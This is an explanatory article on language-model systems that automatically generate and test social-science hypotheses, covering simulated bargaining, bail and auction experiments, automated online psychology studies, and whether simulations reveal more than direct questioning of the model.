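# Automated hypothesis generation and testing with language models in social science: what it can and cannot establish

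## What does it mean to automate the search for and testing of social-scientific hypotheses?

Social scientists study how people behave, such as what they buy, how they vote and whom they hire. In much of their empirical work, they propose that one thing affects another and then collect data to find out whether it does. Since 2024, researchers have built computer systems that do most of this work with little or no human help. A person types in a situation or a broad subject, and the system returns a hypothesis, a test of it, a statistical result and sometimes a finished paper.

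These systems are built on language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text that produce text in reply to a prompt. The user supplies the prompt, such as a question, a set of instructions or a description of a person to imitate. On its own, a language model replies once and stops. Programmers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools and running it repeatedly, so that it can write code, run it, read the error message and try again.

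### The steps of a study

Suppose two people are bargaining over a mug, and an economist wants to know whether a bigger budget makes the buyer more likely to get it. She would choose an outcome (whether a sale takes place) and propose a cause (the buyer's budget). Together these make a hypothesis, a statement that data could contradict. She would then design a test, decide how to analyse the results, find participants, run the test, estimate the effect and draw a conclusion. The example comes from *Automated Social Science* (Manning, Zhu and Horton, 2024), whose system simulated the bargaining 405 times with a language model as both buyer and seller.

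Watching real buyers could mislead a researcher. People with more money may also be more practised at haggling, or may shop where sellers are keen to deal, so their budgets may not be why they buy more often. Statisticians call this confounding. A randomised experiment guards against it by assigning budgets at random, so that buyers with $20 and buyers with $10 differ in other respects only by chance. The simulated version guarded against it by trying every combination of nine budgets, nine minimum prices for the seller and five degrees of sentimental attachment to the mug, 405 in all.

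On average, each extra dollar of budget raised the chance of a deal by 3.7 percentage points. This is an effect estimate, the estimated change in an outcome when one cause changes by one unit. Another 405 conversations would have given a slightly different estimate, and the standard error measures how much estimates typically vary across such repetitions. The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if the budget made no difference. It was below 0.001, which means the estimate was more than three standard errors from zero. The evidence for an effect of the seller's attachment was weaker. Each step up the scale lowered the chance of a deal by 2.5 points, with a p-value of 0.044. If attachment had no effect, about one in 23 such studies would still produce an estimate at least that far from zero by chance.

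Both measures concern noise in the data at hand. When the bargainers are programs, a tiny p-value is strong evidence against a fluke inside the simulation, and running more conversations can make it even smaller. But it isn't evidence that real buyers behave the same way.

A structural causal model sets out the whole hypothesis as a diagram or a set of equations stating which variables cause which others. For the mug, leaving out the constant, the fitted equation is:

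chance of a deal = 0.037 × buyer's budget − 0.035 × seller's minimum price − 0.025 × seller's attachment

The straight lines are a simplification, since an extra dollar presumably matters more to a buyer with $12 facing a seller who wants $13 than to a buyer with $25 facing a seller who wants $3. But the equation is convenient for automation because it specifies what to vary, what to measure and which calculation to run. Manning and colleagues argue that without such a blueprint, the number of possible choices at the later steps would grow enormously.

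The order of the steps matters too. A study is confirmatory if the economist settles her hypothesis and analysis before she sees any data, and its p-value then has its standard interpretation. It is exploratory if she searches the data for patterns and reports the striking ones. Exploration is a good way to find ideas, but if she tests twenty causes that have no effect, on average one will pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance. Researchers therefore often record their plans beforehand, in a pre-analysis plan or a public preregistration. This precaution is more important when an agent can run hundreds of analyses in an afternoon.

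### What a machine can take over

Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Practice of Science*, listed four things that make a scientific task hard to automate: scattered or unreliable inputs, too many options to search, a need for physical equipment, and a goal that nobody can state precisely. By these criteria, choosing a research question looked difficult because it draws on colleagues' opinions, the news and funding announcements. Statistical estimation looked much easier, at least after someone had specified the model. Agents have since made progress on both tasks.

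The evidence on analysis is clearer. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, gave two coding agents the data and code behind 54 published papers and set them 221 tasks. Claude Code got 93.4% right and Codex 62.1%. Apart from ten deliberate exceptions, the set included only results that people had already reproduced, and the original researchers had already decided how to analyse the data. Claude Code's high score therefore shows that an agent can execute an analysis, including dealing with broken file paths and missing software, but the tasks didn't test whether it can choose a sensible one.

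In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) specified only a broad area, societal problems that open data could illuminate, and left the rest to an agent. Across five consecutive runs, the agent generated 77 candidate questions, and in each run it picked one, carried out the study on a laptop and wrote a paper. During development, Fujimura had removed a restriction to computer science and added one sentence about societal problems. Fourteen of the next 15 candidates concerned such problems, and the topic of the chosen study changed from software caches to contaminated drinking water. Other instructions changed at the same time, so this was not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that whoever writes the opening instructions still has considerable influence over which question is chosen.

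The remaining step to automate is data collection. Musslick and colleagues counted social experiments among the tasks that might need advanced robotics. Builders of automated systems have found cheaper ways to get data, and their choice largely determines what conclusions their results can support.

### Three sources of data

One option is to replace human participants with simulated subjects, which are language models prompted to answer or act as a described person would. In a simulated experiment, all the participants are simulated subjects. Such experiments are attractive because they are fast and cheap. The mug sale and three other experiments by Manning and colleagues took about five hours and cost a little over $1,000 in total. *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026) presents a system that uses simulation to go from a research question to a written report, with researchers free to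 step in at any stage. A simulated experiment directly measures a program's output, which is evidence about people only to the extent that the program's replies match theirs, and that match needs separate support. David Broska, a graduate student in sociology at Stanford, says "your experiment needs to ground out in human data" (quoted in Miller, *Social Science Moves In Silico*, 2025).

Agents can also run online experiments on people they recruit and pay through websites such as Prolific. In *Closing the empirical loop*, Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues (2025) built a system that proposed hypotheses about visual memory and mental imagery, wrote preregistration reports, analysed data from 288 recruits and drafted three manuscripts. Computing cost about $114 per study, and payments to participants came to about $4,500. The researchers supplied the psychological tasks, obtained ethics approval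 and launched the experiment by hand. Only the first of the three studies collected new data, which the other two reused. For one of those two, the system had calculated that it needed 566 participants, about twice the 277 who gave usable results.

In *auto-psych*, Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) also automated recruitment. Their agents proposed theories of why some sequences of coin flips look more random than others, chose the sequences that would best distinguish between the theories, posted the experiment online and analysed the answers. The researchers ran this process three times, each with three rounds of 40 participants. Every run produced a theory that fitted the data better than four theories adapted from the literature, although the margin was narrow in one run.

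Such results are evidence about human judgment, at least for this task and this kind of volunteer, because real people made the choices and the experimenter controlled what they saw. They did not settle why people judge as they do, because the rival theories predicted much the same answers. Two of the three runs ended with theories in which people compare a sequence with a mental prototype of randomness, while the third ended with a theory in which people weigh how probable it is that a fair coin produced the sequence.

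The remaining source is existing records, such as surveys, government files and sales data. They show what real people did or reported, often in large numbers, and an agent can download them in seconds. But usually nobody assigned the causes at random, so confounding is again a serious problem. The analyst needs an identification strategy, meaning an argument that some comparison within the records comes close to a randomised experiment. For example, if a shop had once posted vouchers to customers chosen at random, its sales records might show how extra spending money affects purchases.

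Automated research on records has already reached a considerable scale. According to *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026), a University of Zurich project called Autonomous Policy Evaluation has produced 912 economics papers written entirely by language models. The system in *HLER* (2026), which leaves the final choice of question to a person, produced complete manuscripts at a computing cost of $0.80 to $1.50 per run. More computing doesn't change whether the records contain a comparison free of confounding, because that depends on how the data arose.

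Researchers can also search records for hypotheses. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, Marini and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent proposes hypotheses and another tests them on data. The system reportedly found two to four times as many statistically significant hypotheses as earlier methods.

### Origins

Automated discovery is older than language models. Musslick and colleagues describe Adam, a robot that formed and tested hypotheses about yeast genes, as the first fully automated machine to discover new scientific knowledge. In economics, researchers first used machine learning to find what their theories were missing. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, recounts her 2019 study with Drew Fudenberg. They trained an algorithm to predict how people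 play simple strategic games, then looked at the games where the algorithm was right and the standard theory was wrong. In those games, players were avoiding risk. Once Liang and Fudenberg added risk aversion to the theory, it predicted as well as the algorithm.

But a person had to look at the algorithm's successes, recognise the pattern and name it "risk aversion". The same was true when Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan used machine learning to find features of defendants' faces that correlated with judges' decisions to detain them. Language models work in ordinary language, so they offered a way to automate that step.

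Language models also offered a stand-in for the people being studied. In 2023 John Horton, an economist at MIT, proposed treating them as simulated economic agents. Economists had long reasoned about *Homo economicus*, an imaginary person who pursues his goals rationally. They give him money, information and preferences, and deduce what he will do. Horton suggested giving the same things to a language model and observing what it does, and called the result *Homo silicus*. He reasoned that the training text is full of people bargaining, complaining about prices and weighing job offers, and that it also includes much of the research literature on such behaviour.

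The current version of the proposal, *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2026), includes an example based on a survey published in 1986. About 82% of respondents to that survey thought it unfair for a hardware store to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm. Horton and colleagues put the question to GPT-4, but varied the new price from $16 to $100 and told the model to hold political views ranging from socialist to libertarian. Across 2,400 answers, GPT-4 generally rated bigger increases as less fair, and its ratings were harsher when it was assigned left-leaning views. The original survey had varied neither factor, so the simulation produced two new hypotheses to test on people, at trivial cost.

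Horton and colleagues regard this as closer to economic theory than to data collection, and say that the results still need confirmation in humans. Liang doubts the comparison with theory, because a theory's predictions for a new situation follow from its assumptions, whereas a language model that behaves like people in one setting is not guaranteed to do so in the next. Her objection is strongest for questions with no human data, where simulation would be most useful. Horton and colleagues concede that there are no guarantees in such cases, and recommend first checking the simulated agents on a related question whose human answer is known. This seems sensible, though it leaves open how closely related the question has to be.

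In 2024 Manning, Zhu and Horton combined the two strands in a single system, in which a language model both proposed the hypotheses and played the subjects, such as a buyer and a seller. But a researcher could skip the 405 conversations and ask the model directly how much an extra dollar matters. What can such a system find that the model could not already state when asked?

The 3.7 percentage points are a fact about GPT-4 bargaining with itself under a particular set of prompts. It is harder to say when a finding like this is also about people. That depends partly on how the finding will be used, since a researcher deciding which of ten experiments to run first can tolerate being wrong fairly often and a government deciding on a policy cannot.

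## How does a system design, run and analyse a simulated experiment by itself?

Manning and colleagues' system starts from a single phrase, such as "two people bargaining over a mug". The researchers wrote more than 50 prompts in advance, with blanks for the scenario and for earlier replies. A Python program fills in the blanks and sends a series of these prompts to GPT-4. The first prompt asks who the people in the scenario are. GPT-4 replies with a buyer and a seller, and the program stores this reply and includes it in later prompts. A researcher can overrule any reply, but the program can also go from the phrase to the statistical results without further human input.

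The paper dates from April 2024 and appeared in 2026 in the proceedings of the ACM Conference on Economics and Computation. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* rejected the version it received but invited a new one. Manning, Zhu and Horton disclose that Horton co-founded Expected Parrot, a company that uses generative AI for market research.

### From a phrase to a regression

The system next prompts GPT-4 for an outcome and a way to measure it. In the mug scenario, GPT-4 proposed whether a deal occurs, coded as 1 for a deal and 0 for none. The system then prompts GPT-4 for the variable's type (continuous, count, ordinal, nominal or binary), its units, its possible values and the survey question that will measure it after the conversation. Some outcomes, such as the average satisfaction of buyer and seller, require several answers. For these, GPT-4 selects one of six ways to combine the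 answers, and ordinary code does the calculation because language models often make arithmetic mistakes.

For each cause, GPT-4 then supplies a list of values to try and a phrase in the second person, such as "your budget for the mug", which the program can paste into a simulated subject's prompt. Some causes are private, meaning that only one subject knows the value, and others are public. The outcome, the causes and an arrow from each cause to the outcome make up the structural causal model. By default, the program assumes that each cause has a linear effect on the outcome.

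The program creates each simulated subject by writing a prompt that gives it a name, a role, a goal, a constraint and a value for each relevant cause. The seller's goal might be to get the highest possible price, and the constraint might be not to accept less than the minimum. The prompt omits age, sex and personality unless the hypothesis concerns them. GPT-4 also checks that the values overlap sensibly, since running conversations in which no buyer could afford the mug would waste money.

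Language models produce text in turns, so the system needs a rule for who speaks next. The researchers wrote six, and GPT-4 selects one for each scenario. Subjects can speak in a fixed order or at random, and a central figure such as a judge can speak every other turn. Two of the rules are more flexible and use a separate language model, the coordinator, which reads the transcript and either names the next speaker or collects a draft from everyone and keeps one. With only a buyer and a seller, the two alternate.

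Deciding when to stop the conversation is harder, because there is no general rule for when real conversations end. After each statement, the coordinator reads the transcript and decides whether the conversation should continue. The system also limits each conversation to 20 statements, partly because GPT-4 could then handle only 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once and each speaker needed the whole transcript. The simulated subjects see how many statements are left. Few real hagglers have such a countdown, and it could plausibly affect how the simulated subjects bargain.

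Once a conversation ends, the program asks one of the subjects or the coordinator the prepared survey questions. In the mug sale, it asked the coordinator whether buyer and seller had explicitly agreed on a price. The program converts each answer into a number, or records a missing value if there is no reasonable answer. It then fits the equation with a standard statistical package, without using a language model.

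### Why the causal model comes first

The structural causal model settles most of the study before the first conversation starts. Each cause determines which subject's prompt must vary, the lists of values determine how many conversations to run, the outcome determines the survey question, and the arrows determine the regression. A program can follow these steps mechanically. If it keeps to the original regression, it also can't try several and keep the one with the most striking result.

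A hypothesis in ordinary English would be less specific. For example, the statement that the buyer's budget and the seller's attachment to the mug affect whether a deal occurs is compatible with several causal relationships. The two causes might act separately, a buyer who notices the seller's attachment might raise her budget, or a seller who notices a generous budget might grow more attached. Each possibility requires different equations.

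The model doesn't determine the subjects' goals, the speaking order, the limit of 20 statements or the wording of the prompts. GPT-4 made some of these choices and Manning and colleagues made others, and they acknowledge that many of their own were subjective.

### The mug sale

GPT-4 proposed the outcome and all three causes. It also chose the nine budgets and nine minimum prices, all between $3 and $25, and the five levels of attachment. Half of the 405 conversations ended in a deal. Each step up in attachment lowered the chance of a deal by 2.5 percentage points, so going from no attachment to extreme attachment lowered it by about 10 points.

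The estimated effects of the budget and the minimum price mostly show that the simulated subjects obeyed their instructions not to overspend or undersell. The buyer's budget covered the seller's minimum in 45 of the 81 possible pairings. If there had been no conversations and a deal had occurred in each of those 45, the deal rate would have been 56%. The same regression would then have estimated the effect of an extra dollar as plus 4.0 percentage points for the budget and minus 4.0 for the minimum price. The simulation's estimates were close to these, at plus 3.7 and minus 3.5.

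The result for attachment differs from the other two because the instructions did not tell a seller who was fond of the item to refuse an acceptable price. It is the most informative of the three results but has the weakest statistical support.

The fitted linear equation also gives impossible results at the extremes. For a buyer with $25 and an unattached seller who would take $3, it puts the chance of a deal above 130%. The estimates are averages over the grid of values and shouldn't be used to predict a single sale.

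### The other three experiments

| Experiment and outcome | Change in cause | Effect estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug sale: chance of a deal | $1 more in buyer's budget | +3.7 points | 0.3 |
| | $1 more in seller's minimum | −3.5 points | 0.2 |
| | One step more attachment | −2.5 points | 1.2 |
| Bail hearing: bail amount | One more prior conviction | +$522 | $207 |
| | One more case heard that day | −$75 | $109 |
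| | One step more remorse | −$1,153 | $603 |
| Job interview: chance of being hired | Passing the bar exam | +75 points | 6.8 |
| | One more friendly phrase | −0.2 points | 0.5 |
| | One centimetre more height | +0.3 points | 0.3 |
| Auction: final price | $1 more in bidder 1's budget | +$0.35 | $0.015 |
| | $1 more in bidder 2's budget | +$0.29 | $0.015 |
| | $1 more in bidder 3's budget | +$0.31 | $0.015 |

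For the bail hearing, as for the mug sale, the researchers typed in only the scenario: a judge sets bail for a defendant who committed $50,000 of tax fraud. GPT-4 added a prosecutor and a defence attorney and had the judge speak every other turn. It proposed three causes of the bail amount: the defendant's number of prior convictions, the number of cases the judge had already heard that day, and the defendant's remorse. Bail averaged about $54,400. Each prior conviction added $521.53 (p = 0.012), but prior convictions accounted for less than 3% of the variation in bail. The number of cases already heard had no detectable effect.

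Manning and colleagues write in their introduction that a remorseful defendant got lower bail. In their results section, they more accurately conclude that the effect of remorse is unclear, since its p-value was 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. They also fitted a model in which the effect of each cause could depend on the others. In that model, the effect of convictions was no longer significant, and the only significant term was the interaction between caseload and remorse, with a p-value of 0.047. Because this model has several terms, one result of this size could easily be chance.

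For the lawyer's job interview, the researchers chose the outcome and the causes, and GPT-4 chose the values to test for each cause. Applicants had or had not passed the bar exam, were between 160 and 195 centimetres tall, and faced an interviewer who was told to use between 2 and 22 friendly phrases. (Conversations were limited to 20 statements, so the interviewer had at most ten turns to fit these in.) Overall, 62% of applicants got the job. Passing the exam raised the hiring rate by 75 points, so nearly everyone who had passed was hired, along with about a quarter of those who hadn't. Neither height nor friendliness made a detectable difference, though a small effect could have gone undetected in 80 interviews.

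The researchers also chose the variables for the auction, in which three bidders competed for a piece of art with a starting price of $50. Each bidder had one of seven secret budgets from $50 to $350, which gives 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 auctions. In theory the price should stop at the second-highest budget, when only one bidder is left. Each bidder is equally likely to have the second-highest budget, so adding a dollar to any one bidder's budget should raise the price by about 33 cents on average, and the estimates for the three bidders are close to that.

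When Manning and colleagues replaced the three budgets with the second-highest budget alone, that variable explained 97.7% of the variation in price. Neither the researchers nor GPT-4 had included it among the original causes. The method is limited in this way because a regression can only test causes that someone has proposed.

In 80 of the 343 auctions, the subjects reached the limit of 20 statements before the bidding had finished, and Manning and colleagues excluded these auctions when they compared prices with the theory. The excluded auctions probably weren't a random selection, because bidding takes longer when at least two bidders have large budgets.

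The paper contains a few other errors. Manning and colleagues give 7 × 7 × 5 as 243 for the bail hearing, when it is 245. Their design table lists 405 runs for the job interview, which is the number from the mug sale. The correct number is 2 × 5 × 8 = 80, which they give in the text. These numerical errors don't affect the estimates. In the abstract, they also credit the system with proposing the causal relationships in every scenario, but it did so in only two, so the abstract overstates how much of the work was automatic.

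### Randomising in advance

Other researchers have let simulated people interact freely and looked for patterns afterwards. In one such simulation, the characters threw parties and went on dates without being told to. Manning and colleagues argue that it is hard to identify causes from such records, and they use their own data to show why.

They used the length of the bargaining conversation as a new outcome. Because the program had varied the three causes independently, regressing length on them gives unbiased estimates of their effects. Both the budget (p < 0.001) and the minimum price (p = 0.026) had a significant effect. They then imagined an analyst who didn't know how the data had arisen and added a fourth cause that looked reasonable, whether a deal occurred. The estimated effects of budget and minimum price shrank towards zero and were no longer significant (p = 0.189 and p = 0.755).

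Controlling for whether a deal was made distorted the estimates because a deal is a result of the budget and the minimum price. Once the regression compares only conversations with the same ending, the groups no longer differ just by chance. For example, buyers with a budget of $6 who got the mug must have met sellers who would take $3 or $5. Statisticians call such a variable a bad control. An analyst could not have spotted the problem from the numbers alone, and Manning and colleagues admit that they were unsure until they could compare the results with the experimental estimates.

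An analyst could instead let an algorithm search for the causal diagram that best fits the data. With four variables there are 543 possible diagrams. Manning and colleagues ran one well-known algorithm, Greedy Equivalence Search, on the bail data. It correctly linked convictions with bail, but rated bail raising convictions as likely as convictions raising bail. Two variables are just as strongly correlated whichever one is the cause, so the data alone couldn't settle the direction. In the experiment, the direction was known because the program had written the number of convictions into the prompt before the hearing began.

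This is a good argument for experiments in general, including those on people. Within a simulation, it guarantees that changing a line of the prompt caused the change in the outcome, but not that the line changed only what the researcher intended.

### Larger simulations

Manning and colleagues' program simulates a few people in one conversation. S-Researcher, the system in *LLM Agents as Social Scientists*, can simulate a whole population because a language model writes new simulation software for each question. The system first turns the user's description into a structured specification, then into a graph of which actions trigger which others, and finally into code, with automatic checks and repairs along the way. Experts rated the code about 4.2 out of 5 on average across 50 scenarios. Leaving out the graph lowered code quality by 35.8%. One round with 100,000 simulated subjects took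 about an hour.

The developers tried the system on three questions, including how local contact shapes culture. For this question, S-Researcher placed 100 simulated subjects on a grid, gave each of them five tastes and habits, and let neighbours influence one another for 100 rounds. Neighbours became more alike, but about 65 distinct cultures remained. The political scientist Robert Axelrod had found the same pattern in a simple computer model in 1997. According to the developers, the system rediscovered it without being given any theory. However, the design made similar neighbours more likely to interact, which is the central assumption of Axelrod's model, so the agreement is not very surprising.

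In another study, S-Researcher proposed three hypotheses about which pupils get a teacher's attention: those who express themselves well, those with good marks, or those from privileged families. It simulated 221 classrooms under each hypothesis, using profiles of 5,525 real pupils from a Chinese survey, and compared the simulated ranking of pupils with the survey's. The self-expression hypothesis matched the survey best, but all three correlations were weak and close together (0.152, 0.122 and 0.113). An ordinary regression on the survey data separated the explanations much more clearly. Communication skills explained 12.1% of the variation in attention, while marks and family background each explained less than 1%. The simulation also showed how attention might build up over time, but it understated how often pupils' positions change. Only 1.8% of its low-attention pupils moved to high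 attention, compared with 16.6% in the survey.

In the most demanding test, a game, group members decided how much to pay into a shared pot after seeing what their leader paid. S-Researcher varied the leader's contribution (2, 5 or 8 tokens) and whether the leader chose it freely or was forced to make it. The developers then ran the same design with 120 people. Across the six conditions, the average contributions of simulated and human followers correlated at 0.915. Both kinds of follower gave more when the leader gave more, and somewhat more when the leader had been forced.

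A correlation across six averages can be high even when effect sizes differ, as they did here. The leader's contribution had a standardised effect of 0.794 on simulated followers and 0.491 on people, while forcing had an effect of 0.104 and 0.251 respectively. People's answers also varied 20 to 300 times more than the simulated subjects' answers. The proposed explanation for the effect of forcing, that followers punish a leader who freely chooses to give too little, fits the human data poorly. Such punishment should be greatest when the leader gives least, but among people forcing had a larger effect at medium and high contributions.

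Outside experts gave the three automatically written reports average scores between 3.47 and 3.89 out of 5. They praised the clear questions and logical flow, and criticised the thin use of earlier research, the shallow discussion and the lack of robustness checks.

In *From Script to Stage*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2025) automate the design differently, using a framework that generates a script for the simulated subjects to act out. They report results consistent with real situations, but this approach makes it especially important to know how much of the outcome the script already contains.

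### Hypotheses a simulator can test

GPT-4 proposed the causes of a mug sale without consulting any literature. *AgentEconomist* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 13,000 papers, mostly in economics, for this step. A user enters a hunch, and the system retrieves relevant papers and then checks which settings of an economic simulator correspond to the hunch. The simulator contains households, firms, a government and a bank, and language models make decisions such as how much to work and what prices to charge. Hypotheses can involve only things that the simulator can vary and measure. If the hunch can't be expressed in those terms, the system must report what is missing and offer a substitute, labelled as one.

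The system then sets up comparison groups that differ in as few settings as possible, runs them, and records the papers, settings and results for the next round. If the evidence is insufficient, it proposes new directions, but the user decides whether to pursue them.

Fifteen people with backgrounds in economics, public policy or related fields tried the system alongside a general-purpose model such as GPT-5.2. They rated the system's hypotheses higher for use of the literature (4.50 against 3.11 out of 5) and for novelty and insight (4.05 against 3.12). They rated the hypotheses before any test, so the ratings don't show whether the hypotheses were right.

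In one session, a user asked whether government support for innovation raises household consumption. In the simulation, consumption rose by 4.3% and income by 27.9%. Chen and colleagues give no standard errors for these figures and say that a typical workload has only five simulated households. They reasonably present the case as a demonstration of the workflow, since the size of such effects depends heavily on the rules built into the simulator.

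### From one experiment to the next

Manning and colleagues did not automate moving to a follow-up experiment. They suggested dropping the causes that had no clear effect, asking GPT-4 for new ones and running the program again. Two systems from June 2026 go from one experiment to the next without help, and both use real participants.

One is auto-psych, the system that studied which coin-flip sequences look random to people. Prystawski and colleagues had it choose the next questions by their expected information gain:

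expected gain = H(M) − Σ P(r) × H(M | r)

H(M) is the current uncertainty about which theory is right, r is a possible answer, P(r) is its probability, and H(M | r) is the uncertainty that would remain after that answer. Suppose two theories are equally credible, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. If one theory gives a 90% chance that a participant will choose the left-hand sequence and the other gives 10%, one answer is expected to cut the uncertainty to about 0.47 bits. If both give 70%, the answer doesn't help tell them apart. An agent drafts 100 to 300 pairs of sequences, and the program selects those expected to reduce the uncertainty most. After each experiment, another agent looks for ways the best theory's predictions differ from people's choices, and a third proposes revised theories.

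*Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoCog, which works on a different task. Participants choose between two products rated by several experts whose reliability they know. The researchers supply the task, the range of permitted experiments and two starting theories, each written as a program that makes choices. In each cycle, agents design experiments on which the two current theories disagree, collect answers online, diagnose why the weaker theory failed and write a replacement. The five cycles included ten studies with 250 people in total.

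In one run, the starting theories were that people follow the most reliable expert who prefers one of the products, and that they count favourable ratings. AutoCog discarded both within two cycles. The average squared error in predicting people's choices was 0.138 for the starting theories and 0.018 for the final two. One final theory was that ratings have diminishing returns, so going from 0 to 1 matters more than going from 4 to 5. The other was that people only consider whether a rating is good enough. The two had almost identical errors, and the researchers chose between them by inspecting plots. More than half of the second theory's predictions were close to an even split, which gave little indication of what people would choose.

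Jagadish and colleagues then preregistered a test of diminishing returns on new participants. Given two advantages of equal size, people preferred the one at the low end of the scale 58.2% of the time. A theory without diminishing returns predicts 50%, so this is good evidence for diminishing returns. Support was weaker for another prediction, that the same differences would matter less when all the ratings were higher. The shift was 2.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.3 to 6.1. Diminishing sensitivity was already central to prospect theory, a well-known account of how people make risky choices. AutoCog's contribution was to find it in a task where the standard theories don't include it.

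AutoCog checks that each theory's program runs and predicts the data, but not that the program matches the accompanying description. It can also search only the experiments and types of model that the researchers allowed. Jagadish and colleagues suggest running early cycles on a language model trained to imitate human behaviour, then recruiting people to test only the theories that survive. That would make the search cheaper, but it could discard a correct theory if the language model's choices differ from people's.

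## Can a simulation reveal something the model could not already say?

The four simulated experiments by Manning, Zhu and Horton took about five hours to run. Asking GPT-4 to predict their results, which researchers call direct elicitation, takes seconds. If the predictions matched the results, there would be little reason to run the simulations. Manning and colleagues tried direct elicitation on their own experiments and found that GPT-4 often predicted the results badly. They concluded that the model "knows more than it can (immediately) tell".

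### Three prediction tests

They began with the auction. They described the experiment to GPT-4 and asked it to predict the final price for each combination of the three bidders' budgets. They scored the predictions by mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the predicted and simulated prices. Squaring makes one error of $100 count as much as a hundred errors of $10. The square root of the score is in dollars and roughly indicates the typical error.

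GPT-4's price predictions had a mean squared error of 8,628, so they were typically off by about $93 when the average price was $187. They sometimes stayed flat or even fell as the second-highest budget rose. Auction theory predicts that the price will equal the second-highest budget. Its mean squared error was 128, so its predictions were typically off by about $11, mostly because the auctioneer's last increment took the price past that budget.

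In another test, GPT-4 had to predict the 12 effect estimates from all four experiments. The prompt contained the causal diagram, the definition of each variable, the values tested and the number of runs. GPT-4 correctly predicted the sign of 10 estimates and whether the estimate would be statistically significant in 10 cases. But its predicted effects were on average 13.2 times as large as the simulation's.

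For each auction, Manning and colleagues then fitted their linear equation to all the other auctions, put the fitted effects into the prompt and asked GPT-4 for the price again. The error fell to 1,505.

| Method of predicting the auction price | Mean squared error | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, asked directly | 8,628 | $93 |
| Guessing the average price every time | about 3,879 | $62 |
| GPT-4, given the fitted equation | 1,505 | $39 |
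| The fitted equation alone | 725 | $27 |
| Auction theory | 128 | $11 |

### Why GPT-4 did so badly

Guessing the average price every time gives a mean squared error equal to the variance of the prices, about 3,879, which is less than half of GPT-4's error. (The variance covers all 343 auctions and the errors cover only the 263 that finished within the statement limit, but the gap is too wide for this to matter.) Nobody could know the average before running the simulation, but guessing $200 every time, the middle of the range of budgets, would have scored about 4,060. GPT-4 would therefore have done better by ignoring the individual budgets, and a simulation doesn't have to be very informative to beat such a poor forecast.

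GPT-4's training text almost certainly also included, many times, the standard textbook rule that an open auction stops near the second-highest valuation. Manning and colleagues don't report asking GPT-4 to state this rule. If it could have, then it failed at applying the rule to three numbers. The simulation avoided this problem because each simulated bidder only had to compare the current price with its own budget. Splitting a hard question into easy steps is an advantage of simulation, but a model can also do this by working through the problem in writing.

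The average ratio of 13.2 is much higher than GPT-4's typical error, mainly because of two effects that the simulation estimated to be close to zero. In the job interview, the simulation's estimate was 0.3 percentage points for each centimetre of height and −0.2 points for each friendly phrase. GPT-4 predicted 10 and 20 points, 33 and 100 times as large. Manning and colleagues note that the average falls to 5.3 without the larger of these two ratios. Without both, it falls to 2.5. The median of all 12 ratios is 1.9, so GPT-4 was typically off by a factor of about two.

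Those two predictions were also impossible. At 10 points per centimetre, the 35-centimetre range of heights would change the chance of being hired by 350 percentage points. Yet GPT-4 correctly predicted that neither effect would be statistically significant, which suggests that it mixed up the units rather than predicted that height would decide the interview. It made a similar mistake with the auction. If every bidder has an extra dollar, the price should rise by about a dollar, so the three effects should add up to about 1. The simulation's estimates add up to 0.95, while GPT-4 predicted 0.5 for each bidder, or 1.5 in total.

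The more interesting wrong sign concerns the seller's attachment to the mug. GPT-4 predicted that each step up in attachment would raise the chance of a deal by 2 points, but in the simulation it lowered the chance by 2.5 points. The instructions did not dictate that result. Manning and colleagues also asked the question 100 times at a higher temperature, a setting that makes replies more varied, and the average prediction was again positive. This is their best example of a simulation producing something that GPT-4 got wrong when asked, although it rests on a single estimate with weak statistical support. The other wrong sign, for friendly phrases, means little because the simulation's estimate was indistinguishable from zero. Averaging 100 quick answers did not improve the predictions overall, as only 8 of the 12 signs were right.

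The test with the fitted equation supports the conclusion least. The equation alone had an error of 725, and GPT-4's error when given the equation was about twice that, at 1,505. Manning and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have made arithmetic mistakes or given weight to other considerations. The improvement from 8,628 to 1,505 shows, unsurprisingly, that GPT-4 can make partial use of a summary of the simulation's results in its prompt, but it doesn't show that the simulation drew out hidden knowledge.

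The fitted equation also lacked the second-highest budget. Manning and colleagues later added it themselves, guided by auction theory, so the most useful idea in the auction came from theory rather than the simulation. They argue that the system could have found this variable if allowed to propose and test enough causes. This is plausible, but they did not try it.

### Predicting oneself and predicting people

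All three tests scored GPT-4 against the simulation rather than against people. For the effect estimates, GPT-4 was told in the prompt that the subjects were copies of itself and that its skill at forecasting their behaviour was being tested. The tests therefore measured whether a model can forecast its own behaviour.

Evidence is mixed on whether models can predict their own behaviour. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first from the same records. The first model did better, which suggests that it had some private access to its own workings. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts the objection that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, and a model is most similar to itself. *Strangers to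 Themselves* (2026) compares models' self-descriptions with forecasts based on how other models behave, and finds that the descriptions are largely generic. A model with a poor understanding of itself would struggle to forecast an auction among its own copies, whether or not those copies resembled people.

For a social scientist, the more useful comparison is between asking a model about people and simulating those people. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, compared the two on 59 questions about economic issues from a 2019 survey of Americans. They had a model answer as one respondent after another and counted the answers, and also asked it directly for the percentage of people who chose each option. They tested three pairs of models, each consisting of a base model, trained only to continue text, and a version with further training, usually to act as an assistant.

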